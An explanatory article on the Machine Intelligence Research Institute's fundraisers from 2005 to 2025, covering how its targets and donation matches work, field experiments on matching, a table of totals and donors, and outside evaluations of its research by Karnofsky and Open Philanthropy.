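# MIRI's annual fundraisers and its individual donors in effective altruism

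## How MIRI's fundraisers work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence smarter than people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Until about 2022 its staff mostly did technical research; since then they have turned to warning the public and policymakers. MIRI is funded by gifts and grants, and for years it raised part of this money through fundraisers, which are public appeals with a stated target and a closing date. It stopped running them after 2019, then ran one more in December 2025.

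Many donors to these fundraisers belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Some members conclude that the best use of their money is preventing malaria, while others conclude that it is lowering the risk of human extinction. In the movement's early years, MIRI was one of very few places to donate toward lowering that risk.

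Some of these donors earn to give, meaning they take a well-paid job, often in software or finance, to donate much of the salary. Someone who earns $200,000 and gives away a tenth can send one charity $20,000 a year. Gifts of that size help explain how a few hundred people can matter to a research group's budget. Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, reported that the summer 2015 fundraiser raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400.

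### Setting the target

MIRI bases its fundraising target on its reserves, which it aims to keep at two years' spending. In its 2025 appeal, its median budget projection for 2026 was $8M, so it needed $16M in reserves. It expected to end December with $10M if no more money came in, and hoped to close the $6M gap with $4.4M from donors and a $1.6M matching grant (MIRI, 2025).

The $8M allows for growth. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1M in 2025, or $14.2M over two years at that rate, so about $1.8M of the target was for expansion. The stretch target of $10M appears to apply the same two-year rule to the top of the projected budget range, since a budget of $10M a year calls for $20M in reserve.

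A target of this kind is the amount MIRI needs to raise to reach a comfortable reserve. With $10M in hand and an $8M annual budget, MIRI could have operated for fifteen months without raising more money. MIRI can also postpone a fundraiser when its reserves are high enough. It had planned one for 2024 but put it off after finding that it already held just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024).

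### How a match works

A match is a backer's promise to add money in proportion to what other people give by a deadline, up to a cap. For the 2025 fundraiser, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offered one dollar for each dollar in donations that arrived before the end of the year, up to $1.6M. SFF is a grantmaker funded largely by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

If a donor gave $1,000 in mid-December, MIRI received that money immediately and the matching $1,000 later. Under the terms in SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a charity sends in copies of its donor receipts after the quarter ends, SFF checks them, and the funder then pays the match. SFF matches partial totals, provided that at least $10,000 of matching money is due for the quarter, so if eligible gifts had stopped at $1M, the funder would have paid $1M and kept the remaining $600,000. Gifts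 beyond the first $1.6M were not matched.

Matches differ in who puts up the money, and so in what happens to it if nobody else gives:

- Sometimes a charity's own regular donors pledge it. In MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), about twenty named backers promised to match gifts dollar for dollar until 31 August.
- An outside pool may offer money to many charities at once and let donors steer it. Britain's Big Give runs roughly on these lines, and Giving Multiplier's *Transparency in Donation Matching* describes a version that stays open all year. If the pool pays out in full whatever happens, a charity that wins a matched dollar takes it from the others.
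- Employers match what their staff give. MIRI asks donors to check whether their company does so. Microsoft, for one, was matching up to $12,000 a year per employee in 2012, to any US charity.
- A grantmaker may award a grant that it pays only as far as other donors match it. SFF's 2025 offer to MIRI was of this kind.

### Whether matches add money

The 2011 challenge drew an objection on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded and where many of the institute's supporters wrote. One reader doubted that twenty regular donors had spare money they would give only if strangers gave too. The reader expected them to donate it anyway after the challenge closed, unless they had committed to spending it on something else, such as a party.

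Guy Srinivasan, one of the backers, adopted the party idea. He had budgeted $1,100 that he did not expect to spend. If the challenge reached its goal, he would give all of it; if it reached 80%, he would give 80% and spend the rest on a party he would not otherwise have held. Microsoft would also match his gift, so the institute would receive three dollars for each dollar that a stranger gave against his share. He called the plan non-binding and admitted changing it after reading the objection. His share was less than 1% of the pool. Another backer reported emailing the organiser the terms of a pledge with a cryptographic signature, which proves who made the pledge but not what that person would have done if it had lapsed.

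One reader gave a more theoretical reply, modelling the backer's choice. The reader assumed that a backer gets satisfaction of *x*^(1/3) from *x* dollars reaching the institute and *x* from spending *x* dollars elsewhere. The two are equal at $1, so the reader concluded that the backer would give $1 without a match. If each dollar brings in another from someone else, the condition becomes (2*x*)^(1/3) = *x*, and the gift rises to √2, about $1.41. The reader compared total satisfaction, but the backer's choice depends on the satisfaction from the next dollar. Correcting this reduces the gifts to about 19 and 27 cents, but the second is still √2 times the first, so a sincere backer can still be willing to give some money only as a match. However, if the other donors would have given anyway, the pledge brings in no new money and the backer has no reason to add the extra 41%.

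One reader pointed out that deadlines and progress bars get people to act, and that a completed drive raises the standing of the charity and its donors. Another guessed that the investor Peter Thiel had used a $400,000 challenge in 2007 to gauge popular support for the institute.

That December, Holden Karnofsky wrote about donation matching in general in *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving*. GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, knew donors who were planning six-figure gifts and would gladly have called them matches. GiveWell chose not to ask them to, because they would give the money anyway. Karnofsky called this illusory matching and guessed that it was the norm. He acknowledged that a funder might want a specific project to happen and pay only if others covered the rest (coordination matching), or might sincerely hold money back to sway other donors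 (influence matching). Influence matching really does double a donor's dollar, but Karnofsky still advised donors to ignore it, because it can draw them from a better charity to a worse one, and because responding to it encourages large funders to put conditions on gifts they would otherwise make freely.

Srinivasan described his party pledge in the comments there. Karnofsky replied that it sounded like extortion. If enough donors refused to give in to such a threat, he argued, the backer would lose the incentive to make it and might simply give. He granted that choosing between the extra dollar now and better incentives later is a judgment call, and compared it to Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about whether other people's predictions of your choice should affect what you choose.

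By 2020 GiveWell was running matches itself. It checked each backer's giving history and told backers it wanted only money they would not otherwise donate. In a trial in late 2019, four donors had put up $250,000, and 740 new donors had matched all of it. The change disappointed at least one effective altruist blogger, in *GiveWell Donation Matching* (2021). A commenter, Richard Chappell, raised the harder problem that money a backer withholds from GiveWell may go to an equally good charity, in which case even a "true" match does little extra good. GiveWell agreed in principle but replied that this is hard to find out, even by asking.

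*The counterfactual validity of donation matching* offers donors a rule of thumb, which is to take a match seriously only if the funder would match gifts to any charity. Many employer schemes meet this test, but matches tied to a single charity, including MIRI's, do not. *Participating in Donation Matching* takes the more relaxed view that most people enjoy a match as an invitation to give together and do not much care whether the backer would have given the money anyway, though backers should answer honestly if asked.

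SFF's match is a better case than the 2011 one because the money did depend on other gifts. But SFF describes its matching pledges as another way to structure money that it would otherwise recommend as an ordinary grant. Applicants choose whether to accept the condition, and SFF's allocation formula gives extra weight to those who do, in proportion to the outside money it expects the match to attract. Some of the $1.6M may therefore exist only because of the match, and some might otherwise have reached MIRI without conditions. SFF also counts gifts that donors had already planned, so a full match doesn't prove that there was new giving. MIRI ended with just over $1.8M from donors. If all of it was eligible, removing any one gift under about $200,000 would still have left enough to fill the match, so hardly any donor individually changed what SFF paid. Donors could not have known this when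 they gave.

### What the field experiments found

Economists have tested whether offering a match leads other people to give more. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) worked with a liberal American civil liberties group that wrote to 50,083 past donors in August 2005. A random third received the ordinary letter. The rest received the same letter with the offer of a match at 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1. The match raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%, and the revenue per letter, excluding the matching money, from 81 to 97 cents, a gain of 19%. The 2:1 and 3:1 matches did no better than the 1:1 match. The average gift among those who gave hardly changed, so the gain came from more people giving. It also came almost entirely from states that had voted for George W. Bush, where the group's supporters were in a political minority.

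The ordinary letter in that experiment did not mention any major donor. Some of the 19% may therefore reflect the news that somebody rich believed in the cause, and not the prospect of a doubled gift. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, separated the two. With the Bavarian State Opera they sent 14,000 opera-goers one of four letters about a music project for disadvantaged children:

| Letter | Average gift | Average received, with match |
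|---|---|---|
| No mention of a lead donor | €74.3 | €74.3 |
| Lead donor has pledged €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| Lead donor adds 50% to each gift | €101 | €151 |
| Lead donor adds 100% to each gift | €92.3 | €185 |

Response rates differed little, ranging from 3.5% to 4.2%. Both matches did better than not mentioning the large gift, but people gave the most of their own money when that gift was already certain. A charity whose backer will give regardless therefore does better to announce the gift than to call it a match, though it should accept a match if the backer insists on one.

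The wider literature is more favorable to matching, though results vary. Epperson and Reif (2017), in *Matching Schemes and Public Goods*, reviewed earlier studies and found that matches mostly raise the total a cause receives without reducing what individuals give. Clochard, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, pooled 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. They measured elasticity, the percentage change in giving divided by the percentage change in its price; a 1:1 match cuts the price of getting a dollar to the charity from $1 to 50 cents. The pooled elasticity for donors' own gifts, excluding the match, is −0.50, or −0.29 after a correction for publication bias. This implies that a 1:1 match raises those gifts by 14% to 25%, a range that includes Karlan and List's result. But the pool mixes matches with tax-style rebates, and results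 vary so widely between studies that a new one could plausibly find that a match lowers gifts.

Karlan and List found that matching had a stronger effect on people whose past gifts fell below the median of $35. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* summarises a later experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, where matching raised giving by 37%, and attributes this to poor donors' greater sensitivity to price. The effect may fade over time. Meier's *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?* followed students in Zurich, and according to Karlan and List, those who had received a match gave less over the long run than those who had not.

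MIRI's donors differ greatly from the people in these experiments. Karlan and List excluded anyone who had ever given more than $1,000, and the average gift to MIRI in the summer of 2015 was more than twice that. If matching has less effect as gifts and incomes grow, it should have the least effect on the people who supply most of a MIRI fundraiser's money. A new donor with $50 to give may be more like the people in the experiments. Karlan and List also counted only gifts made to one charity within a month of the letter. A donor who has decided to give away a tenth of their salary has a roughly fixed sum to give, so a match can change where or when they give it without increasing the total. On this evidence, a gain of a fifth seems closer to the most MIRI could expect from a match than to the likely result.

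### The public support test

Small gifts also help MIRI under US tax law, which favours charities with broad public support. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) measures this support over five years, the current one and the four before it. In that period, a charity like MIRI should get at least a third of its total support from the public. A charity that falls short can still qualify with 10% if other facts, such as a steady effort to attract public donations, count in its favour. Money from any one donor counts as public support only up to 2% of the five-year total. Gifts below that limit count in full, as do most grants from governments and other publicly supported charities.

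Suppose a charity takes in $10M over the five years, with $7M from one rich backer and $3M from 1,500 people who give $2,000 each. The 2% limit is $200,000, so the charity may count all of the $3M but only $200,000 of the backer's $7M. Its public support is $3.2M, or 32%, and it fails the one-third test. If a hundred more people give $2,000 each, the total rises to $10.2M and the limit to $204,000. Public support is then $3.404M, or 33.4%, and the charity passes. For a charity with a single large backer, each dollar of modest gifts allows it to take about $2.19 from the backer and still pass the one-third test, or $11.50 under the 10% test.

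The Singularity Institute made this argument in the 2011 LessWrong discussion, telling supporters that it was running short of public support and that small donations would let it accept more from its major donors. MIRI, its successor, has more room. If MIRI's income matches its recent spending of about $7M a year, the 2% limit is about $700,000 per donor over five years (the Institute gave the period as four). MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists only eight active supporters whose lifetime totals exceed that, four of them individuals.

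## What MIRI's own reports show

MIRI usually announced the results of its fundraisers on its own blog, so most of what outsiders know about the totals comes from MIRI itself. Until early 2015, MIRI built its fundraisers around matching donations, and it reported donors' gifts and the matching money as one total. For instance, half of the $250,000 in MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) came from donors and half from the backers Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans. Matching money also makes up half of the totals in MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011), *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) and *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013). Some drives met their goal only shortly before the deadline. In August 2013, MIRI posted on Facebook that it was $555 short with a few hours left, and Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount eight minutes later, according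 to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013).

The record before 2010 is thin. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, lists a first challenge in the winter of 2005–06, in which Peter Thiel matched $100,000. Thiel also backed the 2007 challenge described in Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). Two supporters later recalled that it fell short, and one of them put the total at about $270,000. The best source for the drive that closed in February 2010 is a LessWrong thread, *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge*. After the post went up, about 45 people gave some $4,500, an average of about $100. One commenter was giving 22.5% of a year's gross income.

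Targets up to early 2014 exclude the match, while the 2025 target includes it. All the totals include matching money where there was any.

| Fundraiser | Target | Total | Donors | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2005–Feb 2006 | $100,000 | $200,000 | not given | Thiel, 1:1 |
| 2007 | $400,000 | about $270,000 (from memory) | not given | Thiel |
| 2008 and most of 2009 | no source found | no source found | – | – |
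| To 28 Feb 2010 | $100,000 | $200,000 | not given | 1:1 |
| Dec 2010–Jan 2011 | $125,000 | $250,000 | not given | Tallinn and Evans, 1:1 |
| Summer 2011 | $125,000 | $250,000 | not given | about twenty backers, 1:1 |
| Winter 2011–12 | no source found | no source found | – | – |
| Summer 2012 | $150,000 | $300,000 | not given | several backers, 1:1 |
| Dec 2012–Jan 2013 | $115,000 | $230,000 | not given | 1:1 |
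| Summer 2013 | not given | $400,000 | "dozens" | yes, terms not given |
| Winter 2013–14 | fill a $250,000 match | $333,000–$400,000 (estimate) | not given | Thiel, 1:1 or 3:1 |
| Summer 2014 | no source found | about $410,000 (estimate) | – | – |
| Winter 2014–15 | not given | $200,000 | 80+ | yes, terms not given |
| Summer 2015 | $250,000 to $6M, in five steps | $631,957 | 263 | none |
| Dec 2015 | several | $351,298 | 175 | none advertised |
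| Sep–Oct 2016 | $750,000 (top $1.25M) | $589,248 | 251 | employers only |
| Dec 2017 | $625,000 (top $1.25M) | $2,504,625 | 358 | $300,000 from poker players |
| Nov–Dec 2018 | $500,000 (top $1.2M) | $951,817 | 348 | about 37% of the total |
| Dec 2019 | $1M | $601,120 | 259+ | $45,915 from Facebook, plus employers |
| Dec 2025 | $6M (stretch $10M) | $3,402,437 | about 350 | $1.6M from SFF |

The winter 2014–15 figures come from *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. The summer 2014 figure is inferred from MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), which gives an average of $340,000 over five years for earlier summer drives. If that average covers the four summers from 2011 to 2014, the summer 2014 drive raised about $410,000.

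Several of the other figures are inexact. MIRI first reported $351,298 for December 2015. A newsletter in Future of Life Institute's *Why MIRI Matters, and Other MIRI News* (2016) gives $351,411 from 176 people, including some surprise matching donors. By that summer, MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) gave a lower figure of $328,148 and noted that small corrections are common. What counts as a gift has also changed. The 2016 total includes pledges to give later that year. The terms in MIRI's *Summer Challenge* (2012) allowed donors to earmark money for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training group that MIRI was then setting up, so some of that summer's total may have paid for CFAR's work. The recent donor counts are probably too low, because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person in 2019 and 2025.

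### Thiel's three-to-one offer

In winter 2013 Thiel matched ordinary gifts at 1:1. He matched at 3:1 for donors who had previously given MIRI less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least $5,000. His total was capped at $250,000. Employer matching counted toward the $5,000 minimum, so a donor whose employer matched the full gift could qualify with $2,500 (MIRI (2013)). The drive finished three weeks early with ten new large donors. MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) describes that number as uncommonly high and attributes the speed to the 3:1 offer.

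The match ratio partly explains that speed. At 1:1, donors would have had to give $250,000 to use up Thiel's money, but at 3:1 they needed to give only $83,333. Ten gifts of $5,000 or more would have drawn at least $150,000 from him, leaving no more than $100,000 to match everyone else's gifts. The gifts that filled the cap therefore totaled between $83,000 and $150,000, which is the basis for the table's estimate. After the match ran out, MIRI told undecided supporters to give to CFAR.

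MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across MIRI. Of about 35 who replied, 21 had read Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or its predecessor, Overcoming Bias, and four had read his Harry Potter fan fiction. In MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that it was still very difficult to win donors without long prior exposure to effective altruism, applied rationality, or ideas about extinction risk and advanced AI. He planned to steer new contacts toward those communities first and usually not to press them for money right away.

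### Fundraisers without a match

MIRI dropped the match in summer 2015. Soares explained that the large donors who would normally have put up matching money were giving to the fundraiser directly. MIRI (2015) described what it would do at five levels of funding instead of setting a single goal. At $250,000 it could hire one to three more researchers, and at $6M it would start a second research team with a different approach.

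The drive raised more than any before it. Its total includes the would-be matchers' gifts, so it is best compared with earlier totals that include the match, the highest of which were around $400,000. But other things had changed besides the format. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, and Elon Musk had put $10M into grants for AI safety research. MIRI also grew in 2015 even though Thiel stopped giving that year.

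MIRI ran only one fundraiser in 2016, and it ended $160,000 below its lowest target. Donors made up the difference in November and December, after the fundraiser closed (MIRI (2016)). A missed target can therefore mean that the money came later. MIRI had been advising December donors to pledge early or give outside the fundraiser.

### Who gave in 2017

The 2017 fundraiser brought in four times as much as the one before, and MIRI published enough detail to show where the money came from:

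| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | $763,970 | 31% |
| Christian Calderon | $367,575 | 15% |
| Poker players' match | $300,000 | 12% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a grantmaker | $100,000 | 4% |
| Marius van Voorden | $59,251 | 2% |
| 42 donors of $5,000–$50,000 | $631,595 | 25% |
| 75 donors of $500–$5,000 | $113,556 | 5% |
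| Remainder | $168,678 | 7% |

Excluding the poker players' match, Buterin and Calderon gave just over half the money, and the 46 donors of $5,000 or more gave 87%. Roughly 235 of the 358 donors must have given less than $500 each. Together they gave at most about $118,000, so the remainder probably includes some of the $100,000 or more that MIRI received from donors' employers. About two-thirds of the donors therefore supplied at most 5% of the total.

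Even without the gifts from Buterin and Calderon, the drive would have raised $1.37M, which is above its top target. MIRI had set its targets without counting on large surprise gifts because it thought relying on them was unwise (MIRI (2017)).

Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley offered to match gifts to MIRI and nine other organisations. They worked with Raising for Effective Giving, a group that raises money for charity among poker players. MIRI's donors reached the $300,000 cap within two weeks.

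About 66% of the 2017 money, or $1.65M, arrived as cryptocurrency, including the poker players' match. In MIRI's 2013 fundraising year, Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment network, had given it $525,000 worth of Ripple's currency, XRP. MIRI got about $227,000 from selling the first quarter of its holdings. In 2018, with prices much lower, cryptocurrency holders supplied only about 6% of the fundraiser, or $57,000. That drop in dollars was slightly larger than the fall in the fundraiser's total from 2017 to 2018. Other money rose from about $850,000 to $895,000, but only because the 2018 figure includes a new match from poker players.

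### The matches of 2018

Matching money made up about 37% of the 2018 total, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*. The largest part, $229,000, came from Smith's next drive, now called Double Up Drive. Its backers had set aside $200,000 for MIRI and Raising for Effective Giving. When the pool ran out a day early, Martin Crowley matched whatever else came in. Employer matching added more than $62,000.

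On Giving Tuesday, a day of charitable giving after Thanksgiving, Facebook and PayPal offered $7M in matching funds to all participating charities, first come, first served, with limits of $2,500 per gift and $20,000 per donor. The money ran out in the sixteenth second. By then eleven MIRI supporters, some following a tip sheet that MIRI had written, had made 20 gifts worth $40,072. In 2019 the same sum lasted 14 seconds, and MIRI's supporters secured $45,915 of it, nearly all of which would otherwise have gone to other charities.

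WeTrust, a cryptocurrency company, used a formula that rewards the number of donors as well as the amount they give. Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl had proposed it under the name Liberal Radicalism. In the basic version, the organiser takes the square root of each gift, adds the roots and squares the sum. The match is that figure minus what donors gave. A single gift of $100 produces 10², or $100, so it earns no match. A hundred gifts of $1 produce 100², or $10,000, so they earn $9,900. An organiser with a limited pool scales the matches down.

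The formula favored MIRI. Of the 18 charities, MIRI came first with 64 qualifying gifts worth 147.8 ether (Ethereum's currency), and the second-place charity drew 22 gifts worth 23.9 ether. MIRI received over 91% of WeTrust's pool, but would have received at most 86% if WeTrust had divided the pool in proportion to the money given. The campaign brought MIRI only a little over $31,000.

### The 2019 shortfall

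The 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120 toward a target of $1M. In MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, Colm Ó Riain, who ran its fundraising, listed eight possible reasons and said that MIRI did not know how much each had contributed:

- Cryptocurrency was worth much less than in 2017, and some donors said they were waiting for a better price.
- MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research by default. Some donors disagreed with the policy, and others felt they could no longer judge the work.
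- Changes to US tax deductions in 2018 had led some supporters to change the size and timing of their gifts.
- MIRI took part in one outside match that it considered counterfactual, down from three in 2018.
- It had grown, so donors may have thought that an extra dollar would do less good.
- One to four large donors shape each year's total, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.
- Some supporters had given up earning to give and taken jobs working directly on the problems they cared about.
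- MIRI had encouraged people to give sooner rather than later, which may have pulled gifts forward into 2017 and 2018.

The fourth reason explains most of the fall from 2018, because the matching money was missing. Excluding matches, donors gave about $600,000 in 2018. The 2019 total includes Facebook's $45,915, so donors gave at most $555,000 that year, or about $493,000 if employers matched as much as they had in 2018. Donors' own giving therefore fell by roughly 7% to 18%, while the headline total fell by 37%. Large donors explain more of the gap with 2017, when Buterin and Calderon alone gave $1.1M.

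It is harder to tell how many donors MIRI lost because of the secrecy policy or the career changes. The donor count fell by a quarter, but MIRI also had far more anonymous donors than before, possibly because of new privacy laws in Europe and California.

### The years without fundraisers

In November 2020 MIRI said it would not run a formal fundraiser that year, though it would still take part in Giving Tuesday and other donation matches. It later said it had gone so long without a fundraiser because the support it received in 2020 and 2021 had made fundraisers unnecessary (MIRI).

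The Timelines chronology gives the amounts of some large donations to MIRI. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7M over two years, about $1.5M of which came from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In May 2021 MIRI announced that an anonymous donor had given it $15,592,829 in the cryptocurrency MKR and that Buterin had given it 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159.

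The anonymous gift was far larger than the table's total up to 2019, which is about $8.7M. MIRI could spend no more than $2.5M of it a year through 2024, and the rest became available in 2025. MIRI was spending between $5.4M and $7.7M a year then, so the gift could cover a third to nearly half of its costs. The other large gifts helped cover the rest, and reserves were still high enough in 2024 for MIRI to postpone its planned fundraiser.

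### The 2025 fundraiser

Before its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI was unsure how many of its past donors would fund its newer work of warning the public. About 350 people gave $1,802,437, and SFF added its full $1.6M. Excluding SFF's money, 155 returning donors gave 62% of the total, averaging about $7,200 each, and 195 new donors gave the rest, averaging about $3,500. Around 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

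MIRI received most of the money near the end of the fundraiser, with $514,853 arriving before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on the last day. MIRI says that many donors rallied to secure the match, but the tax year ended on the same day, so the timing alone doesn't show whether donors were responding to the match or to the tax deadline. In January MIRI had counted just over $1.6M, barely enough for the full match. The total rose to $1.8M after MIRI added cheques in the post, employer matches and other payments that belonged to December.

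MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser its largest ever. That is true if matches are included, with $3.4M raised against $2.5M in 2017, though US prices rose by roughly 30% between the two drives, which accounts for most of the difference. Without the poker players' and SFF's matches, the 2017 drive raised more, at $2.2M against $1.8M. MIRI had also become much bigger. The 2017 drive raised more than the $1.9M that MIRI expected to spend that year, while the 2025 drive covered less than half of a year's spending of $7.1M. But Buterin and Calderon gave half of the 2017 money, and MIRI has not published its largest gifts from 2025, so it is unclear whether its other donors gave more or less than they had eight years earlier.

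The fundraiser reached 57% of its $6M target, and MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 fundraising. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9M to complete the goal, and soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10M. Those two gifts totaled seven times what the 350 donors had given in December.

MIRI's updates page listed no new fundraiser on 3 December 2026. MIRI's target of keeping two years' spending in reserve would explain that. The fundraiser and the two later gifts add $16.3M to the $10M it already expected to hold. If all of that money has arrived and MIRI spends the $8M it budgeted for 2026, it will finish the year with about $18M, more than two years' spending at that rate.

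## What outside evaluators told donors

Most donors could not easily judge MIRI's research, so they had reason to listen to the few people who had studied it closely. GiveWell declined to recommend MIRI, but three people at its offshoot, Open Philanthropy, later suggested MIRI to donors or gave to it themselves. These were weaker endorsements than a formal recommendation, which puts an evaluator's reputation behind a charity. Staff members who suggest a charity speak only for themselves, and those who announce a personal gift may not be advising others to give.

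### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

GiveWell (2010) published Karnofsky's view that AI carried enormous risks but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) explained at length why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. He relied on the institute's public writing and on long discussions with its supporters and others. His colleagues agreed with the conclusion, but he presented the arguments as his own.

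The institute hoped to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals that fit human values, which it called Friendly AI. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do this safely. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the makers turned such an AI on, even if a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked the design, because the makers could not have tested the theory by experiment first.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would carry out whatever action it scored highest. Nearly all existing software can run as a tool, and he expected the same of advanced AI. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's idea of Friendly goals would prove irrelevant. He concluded that the institute's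 work would most likely not affect the risk of extinction, and that if it did, it would raise the risk.

His criticisms of the organisation were easier for a lay donor to check. He had seen no statement from its best-known backers, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, that they agreed with its specific views. Its staff seemed to think they were unusually rational, but lacked the achievements to support that belief. They rarely took on projects whose success outsiders could verify, and they spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. A theft in 2009 had cost the organisation $118,803, or 22% of that year's budget.

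Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a gift. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky did too. He advised donors who cared about extinction risk to use a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants to other groups later. He thought withholding money would give the institute a reason to improve and might serve its mission better than donating. He did not want to cut off its funding entirely, and the case for some funding seemed stronger to him than the case for as much as it already had.

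Muehlhauser, by then the executive director, read a draft and said that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had failed to answer clearly in writing. Yudkowsky replied that making tools safe would take the same specialists as making agents safe, because a tool that draws up plans can go wrong in many of the same ways. Muehlhauser added that if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. He conceded much more about the organisation, saying that it had not tried hard to win endorsements and that its leaders had often run it badly. It had since won judgments against the two former employees who took the money, and at least three staff members now checked the accounts.

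Muehlhauser objected to the advice to withhold donations, arguing that reforms cost money and that reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new one. But he and Yudkowsky disagreed in public about how much the reforms depended on donations. Yudkowsky wrote that the recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that many had cost very little and came straight from a beginner's handbook on nonprofits. Yudkowsky answered that donations had kept the institute going long enough to hire Muehlhauser, whose hiring led to the reforms.

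The critique did not visibly reduce giving, and the institute's fundraiser that summer raised more than the one a year before. In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that his views on AI risk, on the effective altruism community and on the need for measurable feedback had shifted "fairly dramatically". He had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons not to worry, perhaps including the difference between tools and agents, but he changed his mind after getting to know the field.

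### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, with Karnofsky as its executive director, gave MIRI a one-year grant of $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Open Philanthropy published a long explanation because it expected donors to want a frank assessment.

The review covered MIRI's theoretical research on how a highly reliable AI should reason. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months, favoring work by newer staff. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth was about software that reasons about its own reasoning. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each written paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate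 student. Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI grants, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans.

The paper on self-reasoning software impressed its outside reviewer. Reviewers disagreed sharply about one of the others and found the rest competent but unimpressive. No outsider reviewed the newest result, logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy likened the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also doubted that the work would matter much, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

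Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5M a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. The reviews ruled that out, but it gave several reasons for not refusing altogether:

- Few people were qualified to judge the research, so the reviewers might be wrong. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic.
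- MIRI brought people into AI safety and was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches, which could help it spot their flaws.
- It had begun a second research programme, closer to mainstream machine learning.
- It had described the problem of matching an AI's goals to human values as early as 2001. Advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that this earned it some support.
- Its senior staff had put a great deal of time into the review.

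The last two reasons are about rewarding work MIRI had already done, so a donor can learn little from them about what the next gift would achieve. Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any sum from nothing to $1.5M a year, and chose the amount that best signalled its attitude. It also warned that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

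Soares replied for MIRI (2016) that the criticisms were generally reasonable, but he was more confident than the reviewers that the papers were important steps. He said two of the papers had led directly to logical induction. He had predicted the poor reception, giving one paper an 8% chance of seeming good to outside reviewers and another a 20% chance. He later explained on the EA Forum that one proof had taken less than a week. In his view, the hard part had been noticing which problem to solve, and a reviewer who sees only the finished proof cannot easily judge that.

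Gregory Lewis, who had complained about MIRI's lack of tangible results more than four years earlier, found the review damning. MIRI seemed to be claiming that even experts needed long conversations with its staff to appreciate its work. But Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before, was still unconvinced after spending those 100 hours on it. Lewis thought this suggested weak research more than poor communication. Soares took much of the blame. He had assumed that Dewey understood him until a write-up by Dewey midway through revealed many misunderstandings.

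Lewis bet Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable to the research. The loser would pay a charity of the winner's choice.

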